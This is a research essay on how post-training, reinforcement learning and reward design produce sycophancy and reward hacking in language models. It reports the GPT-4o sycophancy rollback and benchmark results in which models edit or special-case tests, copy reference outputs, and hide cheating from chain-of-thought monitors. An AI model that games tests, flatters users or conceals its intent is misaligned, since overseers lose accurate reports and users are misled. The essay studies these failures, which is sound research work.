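On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

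The covariance result suggests how a modest change of weights could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer half a point lower than a frank one, and users' ratings score it one point higher. With 30% of the weight on the ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points lower overall, so training reduces flattery. With 40%, it scores 0.10 points higher, and the same amount of training increases flattery.

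The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. OpenAI assesses such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so the trial could miss the same problems as the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

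The episode shows that an ordinary update was enough to produce sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it expected this one to be fairly subtle. But it published no KL divergence, tilt strength or number of training steps, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the pressure was weak as measured by how far the model moved from its starting point. OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and agreement with the Spec is one of the things the company considers when setting rewards. This did not prevent the behaviour when another part of the reward favoured it.

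### How much preference training adds

Even a large amount of sycophancy is weak evidence about the pressure of preference training if the habit comes from pretraining or from example answers. To find its source, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested every major checkpoint of three small open models. They used three benchmarks: the opinion test of Perez and colleagues; SycEval, in which a user disputes correct answers; and ELEPHANT, which tests for excessive validation in personal advice.

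After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a later stage of verifiable-reward training.

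These scores are imprecise. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a more careful benchmark, reports that 9 of 40 answers flagged by SycEval were valid corrections, and that ELEPHANT counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger, already preference-trained models wrote much of the example data, so the examples may pass on sycophancy that some earlier reward model encouraged.

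Yao and colleagues found that part of the disagreement about sycophancy's origins comes from conflating deference to a claim made before a question with giving way when a user objects to an answer. They gave 13 open checkpoints multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim about the answer, and measured how far the claim shifted the odds. Every base model already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, however, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. This included checkpoints trained only on example answers, so a model can learn to give way without any grader.

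Human preference data also contain a weaker bias than the early work might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three datasets for agreement with the user. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

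The same team measured what happens when an AI judge rewards agreement. They selected 20 values likely to make a judge do so, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The rubric had therefore distorted a reasonable principle before training began.

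They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each rubric, and against an opposite rubric for comparison. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew steadily:

| Training steps | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end, all 20 values showed a gap in the expected direction, so the pressure worked reliably but slowly. The model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, compared with 39.9% under the agreeable rubrics. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. For this model, at least, most of the sycophancy did not depend on the rubric.

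### Measurements of 2026 models

Released models now differ widely in sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the stance implied by the user's prompt. Among the current flagships in the 18 models tested, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the prompt gave an instruction instead, every model became much more likely to go along with claims it would otherwise dispute.

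Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar spread in 14 somewhat older models, whose rates of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the question raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. Reading a profile involves no training, so a difference of this size can appear without added optimization pressure.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, on questions of judgement. Across ten of the models, the effect of a fairly confident opinion from the user was about 40 percentage points larger where a model's own repeated answers were split than where they were consistent. The factor a × (1 − a) implies this pattern. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift at all, while Claude Sonnet 5's shifted by 17.5 points on average even on questions it had answered consistently.

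Sycophancy has not clearly worsened as post-training has grown. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations supporting the user than opposing them, but this imbalance had grown only slightly since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant. Developers can also train against sycophancy. Meta built Llama 3.3 70B on the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B and changed only the post-training, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) measured a roughly tenfold fall in sycophancy from the older model to the newer one.

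### A human failing or an exploit

Much of this behaviour looks human. Base models give more weight to claims from professors than from strangers, and models defer most when they are unsure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34% of answers to users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who welcomed it. Many people would also stop correcting someone who clearly did not want correction. On the persona account, preference training may simply have selected a more eager-to-please character from those learned in pretraining.

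Sycophancy is a human failing, but it isn't how a person would interpret a request for honesty. A flatterer asked for honest feedback on a poem understands the request and offers praise instead. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that models internally represent a claim as false while agreeing with it, using many of the same components they use when lying. If so, sycophantic models often understand the request but fail to act on it.

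Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. This pattern fits a considerate person less well, because someone weighing the objection as evidence would resist more when sure. It also limits what we can conclude from the covariance result. The a in the formula is the rate of agreement after the challenge, not the model's doubt about the fact, and a model may be certain of a fact and still have a strong habit of apologizing when challenged.

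Sycophancy can be called an exploit because it earns reward through the graders' mistakes. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming, takes this view and counts it as cheating when a model shifts a probability estimate to suit the user's stated belief or investments. The label fairly describes the result, but it would be misleading if it implied that the model searched for loopholes. Models trained only to imitate examples also give in to users, and the tilt formula requires only an existing habit and a small reward gap.

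The Llama replacement is the most informative case because the behaviour changed a great deal while the base model stayed the same. Post-training can therefore raise or lower the rate of a common human habit, and mistakes in the grader push that rate the wrong way even under mild pressure. The case is much weaker evidence that mild pressure would teach a model something people rarely do, such as special-casing the tests that grade its code.

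## Late 2024 to 2026: reasoning and agentic training adds much more reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar model, R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main driver of this generation of models as verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks the result of each task. This grader was harder to fool, so developers trained for longer and on longer tasks, and many dropped the KL penalty.

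Several measurements suggest that even this much reinforcement learning moves a model only a short way from where it started.

### Rewards that a program can check

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is typical. The model attempts a competition mathematics problem, and a program gives 1 point if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't. The team chose this rule because training against a reward model is prone to reward hacking. It also had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was a whole number, because programs can misread answers written as formulas. For coding tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests.

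Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning ungraded. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that a trained model rarely got right. For two of the problems, none of the correct answers came from sound reasoning, but all of them would have earned full reward in training.

Many of these recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model answers each question several times, and the program computes an advantage for each answer, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

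advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO reinforces a rare success far more strongly than a common one, regardless of how the model reached it. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9. If 15 are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.26. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

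Agentic training applies the same idea to tasks where the model uses tools, such as a command line, and sees the results before its next action. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course describes episodes of more than 20 such turns.

### Training without a KL penalty

*DAPO* dropped the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway, so restraining it is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long answers, also dropped the penalty. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained without one too, in line with published reports of other large runs.

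Agentic recipes have continued the trend. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. His own team tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. DeepSeek, however, kept a penalty for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone.

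Developers still limit how much a model changes in one update. Lambert explains that in the newest recipes, these limits keep the model close to the slightly older copy that wrote the latest batch of answers. They don't limit the total change over training, since many small updates can add up to a large one.

In the tilt formula, removing the penalty amounts to an unlimited tilt. With a learned reward model this would be a recipe for nonsense, but a pass-or-fail reward makes it much milder. All correct answers tie for the highest reward, so the formula removes the wrong answers and leaves the relative odds of the correct ones as they were. If the reference model succeeds with probability s, each correct answer becomes 1/s times as likely, and

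KL divergence = log(1/s)

Training a model to always solve a problem that the reference model solves half the time requires moving it at least 0.69 nats from the reference model. If the reference model solves the problem once in a hundred tries, the minimum is 4.6 nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the closest distribution with perfect reward is the reference model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution that the network can represent, even without a KL penalty.

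Real runs can exceed this minimum. *DAPO* found that with plain GRPO, the answers to some questions soon became nearly identical, whereas the solution closest to the original model would have kept all the correct answers in their original proportions. Lambert shows a run without a KL penalty on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He considers this pattern healthy.

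### Steps, episodes and compute

DeepSeek has disclosed enough to compare training before and after the change. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2,664,000 GPU-hours and all post-training at 5,000, or about 0.2% of the total. R1-Zero started from the same base model, and Khatri and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.75% of the pretraining compute and 20 times V3's entire post-training. The comparison probably exaggerates the change a little, because V3 learned from the outputs of R1 models, and its 5,000 hours presumably exclude the GPU-hours spent training those models.

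The number of episodes has grown less than the compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million episodes. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes in 2019, but their continuations were only 24 tokens long. *DAPO* allows up to 20,480 tokens per answer, and some later recipes allow far more.

A strong result doesn't always require a long training run. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters that trained for only 200 reinforcement-learning steps. Each step used 128 questions with eight answers to each, for a total of about 205,000 episodes, though a single answer could be as long as 160,000 tokens. The same paper puts DeepSeek-V3.2's reinforcement learning at thousands of steps.

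Steps are a poor unit for comparison, because one step covered 512 answers in R1-Zero's training and covers 8,192 in *DAPO*. The compute per step also varies enormously. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), an outside team ran reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2, and each step occupied 512 processors for about 50 minutes.

Much less information is public about the leading closed models. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3, and xAI for a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Neither ratio comes with a starting figure. OpenAI may have started from a very different level than DeepSeek, so multiplying DeepSeek's 3.75% by ten would not give o3's share.

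The *DAPO* team complains that the published accounts of o1 and R1 conceal key training details. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that major laboratories do not usually publish the number of tokens per episode. Without that number, outsiders could not calculate the compute used even if they knew the number of episodes. Laboratories would have to disclose still more for outsiders to calculate how far training moved such a model in nats.

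### Preference training may still be short

Most of the growth has been in training with verifiable rewards, and the preference stage can still be short by comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that all post-training of its open model took about nine days. The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Testing a full range of learning rates for this stage took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. Fine-tuning on example answers took 36 hours for each of four learning rates, with 256 GPUs per run.

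Nemotron-Cascade 2, another recent open model, went through seven training stages after fine-tuning on examples. RLHF was only one of them, and training on long documents, coding and software engineering came after it. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase tenfold without a tenfold increase in training on human or AI judgements.

But the stages all change the same network, so a mild preference stage doesn't guarantee a mild result. OLMo 3, for example, became more sycophantic during verifiable-reward training. Whether a released model still interprets its principles as a person would therefore depends on the whole sequence of stages. If a developer mixes both kinds of reward in one long run, the distinction between short preference training and long verifiable-reward training no longer applies.

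### How a long run finds a rare exploit

The tilt formula assumes that training has converged, but a short run may never sample a rare exploit. Suppose that some exploit turns up once in a million episodes:

| Length of run (episodes) | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 205,000 (SU-01) | 0.2 | 19% |
| 5.3 million (R1-Zero) | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

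The exploit rarely becomes common after one encounter. PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, since the model generated the batch. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *DAPO* raised the limit to 28% because the usual limit kept unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely, which discouraged exploration.

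If the exploit depends on one unlikely token, and each encounter raises its probability by the full 20%, the first encounter takes a million episodes on average, the second takes another 833,000, and the third takes 694,000. The waits keep shrinking and add up to about 6 million episodes. With a limit of 28%, the total is 4.6 million. If the exploit instead needs three tokens, each with a probability of 1%, all three probabilities can rise at once, and the total with the 20% limit falls to 2.4 million.

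These totals are rough because they assume that no other update makes the exploit less likely and that its rate starts at one in a million on every task. A model that understands how its tests work may try an exploit far more often. Still, SU-01's 205,000 episodes would very probably end before this exploit spread, while a run of 10 million would be more than long enough. Duration therefore matters separately from the tilt, which could be unlimited in both runs.

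Whether the exploit spreads also depends on what else earns the reward. If the model solves a task honestly in 20% of its attempts, then under the formula for pass-or-fail rewards, the honest solutions and the exploit both become five times as likely, and the exploit rises only from one in a million to five in a million. If the model can't solve the task honestly at all, only the exploit earns a reward, and in the limit the model always uses it.

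GRPO strengthens this effect on hard tasks. If all 16 attempts at a task are honest failures, the model learns nothing from them, but if one attempt succeeds through an exploit and the other 15 fail, the exploit has an advantage of 3.9. *DAPO* also discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, so more of the easier questions drop out as the model improves. Late in a long run, a growing share of the learning therefore probably comes from tasks that the model often fails, where there are the fewest honest successes to reinforce instead of an exploit. A developer can reduce this risk by removing impossible tasks, without changing the length of the run or the KL penalty.

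### Evidence that the model moves little

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers, mostly using a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained dozens of copies on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same skill at the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept its other abilities almost intact, while the fine-tuned model lost more of them.

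The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation among the language models. The figure of 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a much simpler experiment, in which a small network classified images of digits. (The team averaged the divergence over the starting model's answers, the reverse of the usual measure in preference training.)

The distance seems to stay small because the model learns from its own answers. A simpler method, which trained the model to imitate only its own correct answers, moved it about as little as GRPO did. Fine-tuning on another model's answers moved it further. This is good evidence for the mild view, but Shenfeld and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

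Studies of the network's weights seem to support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning or DPO. The figure was 86% for R1-Zero, despite its long training run. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. When the team repeated the reinforcement learning or DPO but trained only the weights that had changed, they got almost exactly the same model.

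Rounding may explain much of this. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a coarse format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller update to a weight of 1 can be lost. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own training in a finer format, the model performed just as well, but every weight had changed. The finding is therefore better evidence that the updates are small than that they affect only a small part of the network.

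A third argument is based on how much information the rewards provide. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) notes that a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per episode, whereas an example answer can provide some information with every token. The rewards from R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes therefore provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

Schulman tested the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with the smallest adapters worked as well as training the whole network. Even the smallest adapter had about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits that one of the runs could supply.

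A pass/fail reward conveys the most information on average, one bit per episode, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits. But a single rare success can convey much more. A one-in-a-million success conveys about 20 bits, enough to single out one behaviour among a million. The low average limits how much a model can learn in total, but learning a loophole may take very little information.

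### Whether longer training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues asked whether verifiable-reward training teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning easily beat their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, so the training seemed mostly to select among ones they could already produce.

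This supports the persona account's view of post-training as selection, at least for mathematics and code, but not the idea that such training is gentle. The solution closest to the original model would keep every correct answer, so it would not lose the ability to solve its training problems. The loss of coverage on test problems suggests that real training narrows a model more than the reward requires.

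The result also provides little evidence about rare exploits. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts would almost never show up in 128 or even 1,024 samples, so a model that shows no test exploits in those samples may still be able to learn them.

Yue and colleagues suggest that much longer training and interaction over many turns might give models abilities that their base models lack. Some of the runs they examined were short, including a coding run of 832 steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

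The longest open experiment suggests diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, which they describe as 3.5 times the length of ProRL, an earlier project on prolonged reinforcement learning. They found that the success rate R on new problems followed an S-shaped curve as the compute C increased:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, the model has made 50% of its gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase adds only about 8% of the total gain.

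The ceiling can change. Storing one part of the calculation more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models had higher ceilings. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, reports that a larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects on different models.

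Khatri and colleagues measured the average success rate, not pass@k at large k, so their curves cannot show whether long training creates new abilities. They show that a developer can use far more compute for a small gain in reward. The extra training episodes still give the model more chances to find rare exploits, even after its legitimate performance has nearly stopped improving.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

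*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of a small update. The team froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every parameter, which raised the score to 55.2.

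Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so they mainly changed how the model used what it had learned in pretraining. Morris and colleagues note that models in this family may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the effect unusually strong. Small changes can probably bring out bad behaviour too, so a model that has read about cheating on tests may need only a slight one to start cheating.

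A small average KL divergence per token can be just as misleading. In a coding answer of 10,000 tokens, one early token might decide whether the model solves the problem or writes code that passes the test without solving it. If training raises the probability of the second option from 1% to 99% and changes nothing else about the model's behaviour, the KL divergence for the whole answer is 4.5 nats, or less than 0.0005 nats per token. A developer watching the per-token average would see almost no change, even though the model would cheat on nearly every attempt.

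The size of the change in the weights is also a poor guide to the change in behaviour. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tried several measures of how far the weights had moved, and none predicted forgetting nearly as well as the KL divergence did. Some networks whose weights changed little forgot more than others whose weights changed a lot. Even the KL divergence only describes the prompts on which a researcher measures it, so a low figure on mathematics problems can't rule out a large change on a coding task with a weak test.

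## 2025: reasoning models exploit tests they understand

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, so researchers can sometimes tell whether a model misread a task or understood it and took a shortcut anyway. Several 2025 studies found models knowingly taking shortcuts on coding tasks, which made reward hacking a practical concern for language models.

### Exploits that spread during training

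*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to write code that passed a set of tests. The model, from the same generation as o1 and o3-mini, learned two ways to pass the tests without writing working code. Both worked across the training tasks, so the reward kept reinforcing them.

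The team had a weaker model, GPT-4o, look for these exploits. It caught 60% of them from the trained model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, because the model often wrote that it was going to cheat the tests. The team then penalized reasoning that GPT-4o flagged. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing that it would. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of an honest mistake if a developer has trained on the reasoning.

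METR, which measures how well AI systems perform long tasks, reported similar behaviour in finished models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a much larger set of mostly software tasks. METR's main explanation for the difference was that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. A model may be more likely to exploit a grader it understands better.

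One RE-Bench task accounted for many of the cases. The model has to speed up a script that trains another model, and the resulting weights must stay close to those of a reference copy on the same machine. The model can cheat by submitting the reference copy, which meets that condition within seconds without any training. METR found that o3 cheated on this task in nearly every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer's one-week project, found cheating in all 10 runs. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reduced the task to a single prompt asking for a plan and code, and found that o3 cheated 98% of the time, while the Claude models almost never did.

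### Tests that contradict the instructions

In most coding tasks, someone has to read the solution to tell whether it is honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that need by making honest success impossible. It takes competition problems and real software repairs from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench respectively, and uses an AI model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written specification. Any solution that passes must therefore have violated the specification.

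The tasks were 103 competition problems and 349 software repairs, each in two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test required a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required two different results for the same input. Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Under the main instructions, they were not to modify the tests, and if they found a flawed test, they were to stop instead of fitting the code to it.

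GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but on only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. On the conflicting repairs, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognized a test or behaved differently while a test was running, so they often cheated without breaking the ban on editing tests.

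More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The setup also had a large effect on the software repairs, where models cheated more with a full set of tools than in a simpler setup. This pattern was less consistent on the competition problems. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers mostly train models in setups with tools, which would make cheating more likely there. That would be a direct effect of optimization pressure, but they did not test it.

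### What the models knew

After o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its solution followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. This suggests that o3 could recognize what the user intended, but answers given afterwards are weak evidence of what the model knew while it was working, because the sycophancy experiments showed that assistants often admit to mistakes they have not made when a user questions a correct answer.

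What a model writes in its reasoning before it cheats is better evidence of what it understood. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave newer models 20 small programming tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it. The models cheated in 467 episodes. Two AI judges read the reasoning and agreed that the model had recognized the conflict in 454 of these episodes (97%). In 34%, they agreed that the model had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. If the judges were right, misunderstanding could explain at most 13 episodes.

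Models' statements about shortcuts also predicted their behavior poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas about work, and it usually gave moral reasons when asked to imagine human impulses. But it cheated in most of its coding episodes. Ozer and Nti caution that the dilemmas and the coding tasks were quite different, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who had only interviewed the model would have expected it to behave well.

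The models rarely denied that the test contradicted the specification, but they reinterpreted which instructions applied. In one episode, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the tests "the source of truth", and in another it reasoned that the ban on editing tests might be meant only for normal cases, not for a faulty test. A person might make either argument in good faith, but would probably also explain the conflict clearly to the user. Only 30% of the cheating episodes ended with a report that did so.

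In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted its task by claiming that the project had to stay compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not determine whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

### From a test to a written principle

In the coding results, models often understood an instruction without acting on it. This undercuts the argument for the mild view, which is that if a model knows what people mean by "honest" or "helpful", training it on a principle that uses these words should produce roughly the behaviour people expect.

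The tilt formula explains how this can happen, because it has no term for what the model believes the user wants. Understanding matters only if it changes how often the model tries an action, or if the grader rewards honest work more highly. A model that understands a test well may try an exploit more often because it can see that it will work.

A constitution can fail in the same way. An assistant may know that a confidentiality rule does not permit lying and still deny having a system prompt if its graders prefer that reply. A commonsense grasp of language is therefore necessary but not enough to make a model follow a written principle. Without it, the model could follow the principle only by accident.

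The coding experiments do not establish how often this happens with a constitution. In each experiment, following an instruction conflicted with scoring well, and a program computed the score without regard to the instruction. An AI judge applying a constitution reads the principle and may penalize the loophole. The risk is greatest where the judge misses a loophole that the model in training has noticed.

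### How far changed wording helps

In several experiments, a clearer explanation of what the user wanted changed the model's behavior a great deal, which may be surprising if the model already knew what the user wanted. The table's figures for the training script come from the one-week replication, and the rest come from *ImpossibleBench* and *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*.

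| Task | Model | Added or stricter instruction | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting competition problems | GPT-5 | Stop and report flawed tests | 92% | 1% |
| Conflicting competition problems | o3 | Stop and report flawed tests | over 85% | 33% |
| Conflicting software repairs | GPT-5 | Stop if a test is flawed | 66% | 54% |
| Conflicting software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | Stop if a test is flawed | 55% | 50% |
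| Chess against a far stronger program | o3 | Please don't cheat | 72% | 12% |
| Speeding up a training script | o3 | Do not copy the reference model | 10 of 10 | no improvement |
| Speeding up a training script | o3 | Cheating will mean disqualification | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In the chess experiment, neither the request not to cheat nor the warning about disqualification explained what would count as cheating, so o3 must have already known that tampering with the game would count. The replication's author thinks the warning worked because o3 had treated the task as a competition. When the task was written as a casual request from a colleague, with no warning, o3 cheated again.

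Wording was much less effective on the software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the tasks even under the strictest instructions. METR also tried several wordings on its own tasks, and none helped much. Telling o3 not to copy the reference solution greatly reduced cheating in the single-prompt version of the training-script task, but a similar sentence had no effect in the replication, where o3 ran the code itself. Because the results depend so much on the prompt, a single hack rate is weak evidence of a model's general tendency to cheat.

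Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person worked better on the software repairs. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved far less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

Ozer and Nti's original instructions told models to follow the specification and also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They then added guidance that the specification takes priority and that the model should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. With this guidance, models cheated in none of the 280 episodes and reported the conflict in 279.

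This is encouraging for anyone writing a constitution, because even models that would otherwise choose the score may follow a principle that explicitly settles the conflict. But whoever writes the principle has to foresee the conflict. People rely on a shared sense of purpose in cases nobody foresaw, and most of the models chose the score in those cases.

### Impossible tasks, scores and pressure

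Critics can reply that these experiments show more about strange tasks than about models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides good evidence for this. It tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems, with plenty of opportunities to cheat. Nine problems were ambiguous, because the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agents hardcoded answers to the tests in 9 of 27 runs on these problems, but in only 4 of 435 runs on the others.

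The formula for pass-or-fail rewards predicts this pattern: an exploit gains little when honest solutions also earn the reward, and becomes dominant when they can't. The 9 in 27 figure is imprecise because there were few ambiguous problems, but the contrast is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the rates in *ImpossibleBench* greatly overstate how often the same models would cheat on ordinary work. But counting only blatant hacks may understate the problem. On the unambiguous problems, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 gave a partial solution that relied on patterns in the tests about 21% of the time.

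Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for cheating on the conflicting tasks. A programmer might reasonably guess that a specification is out of date if one test disagrees with it, but not that the same input should give two different results. GPT-5 cheated less on the conflicting repairs than on the one-off ones, so guesses about an outdated specification may explain part of the 76%, but it still cheated on more than half of the conflicting repairs. Impossibility doesn't explain cheating on the training-script task, which has honest solutions. Once warned about disqualification, o3 tried plausible ways of speeding up the script in 7 out of 10 runs.

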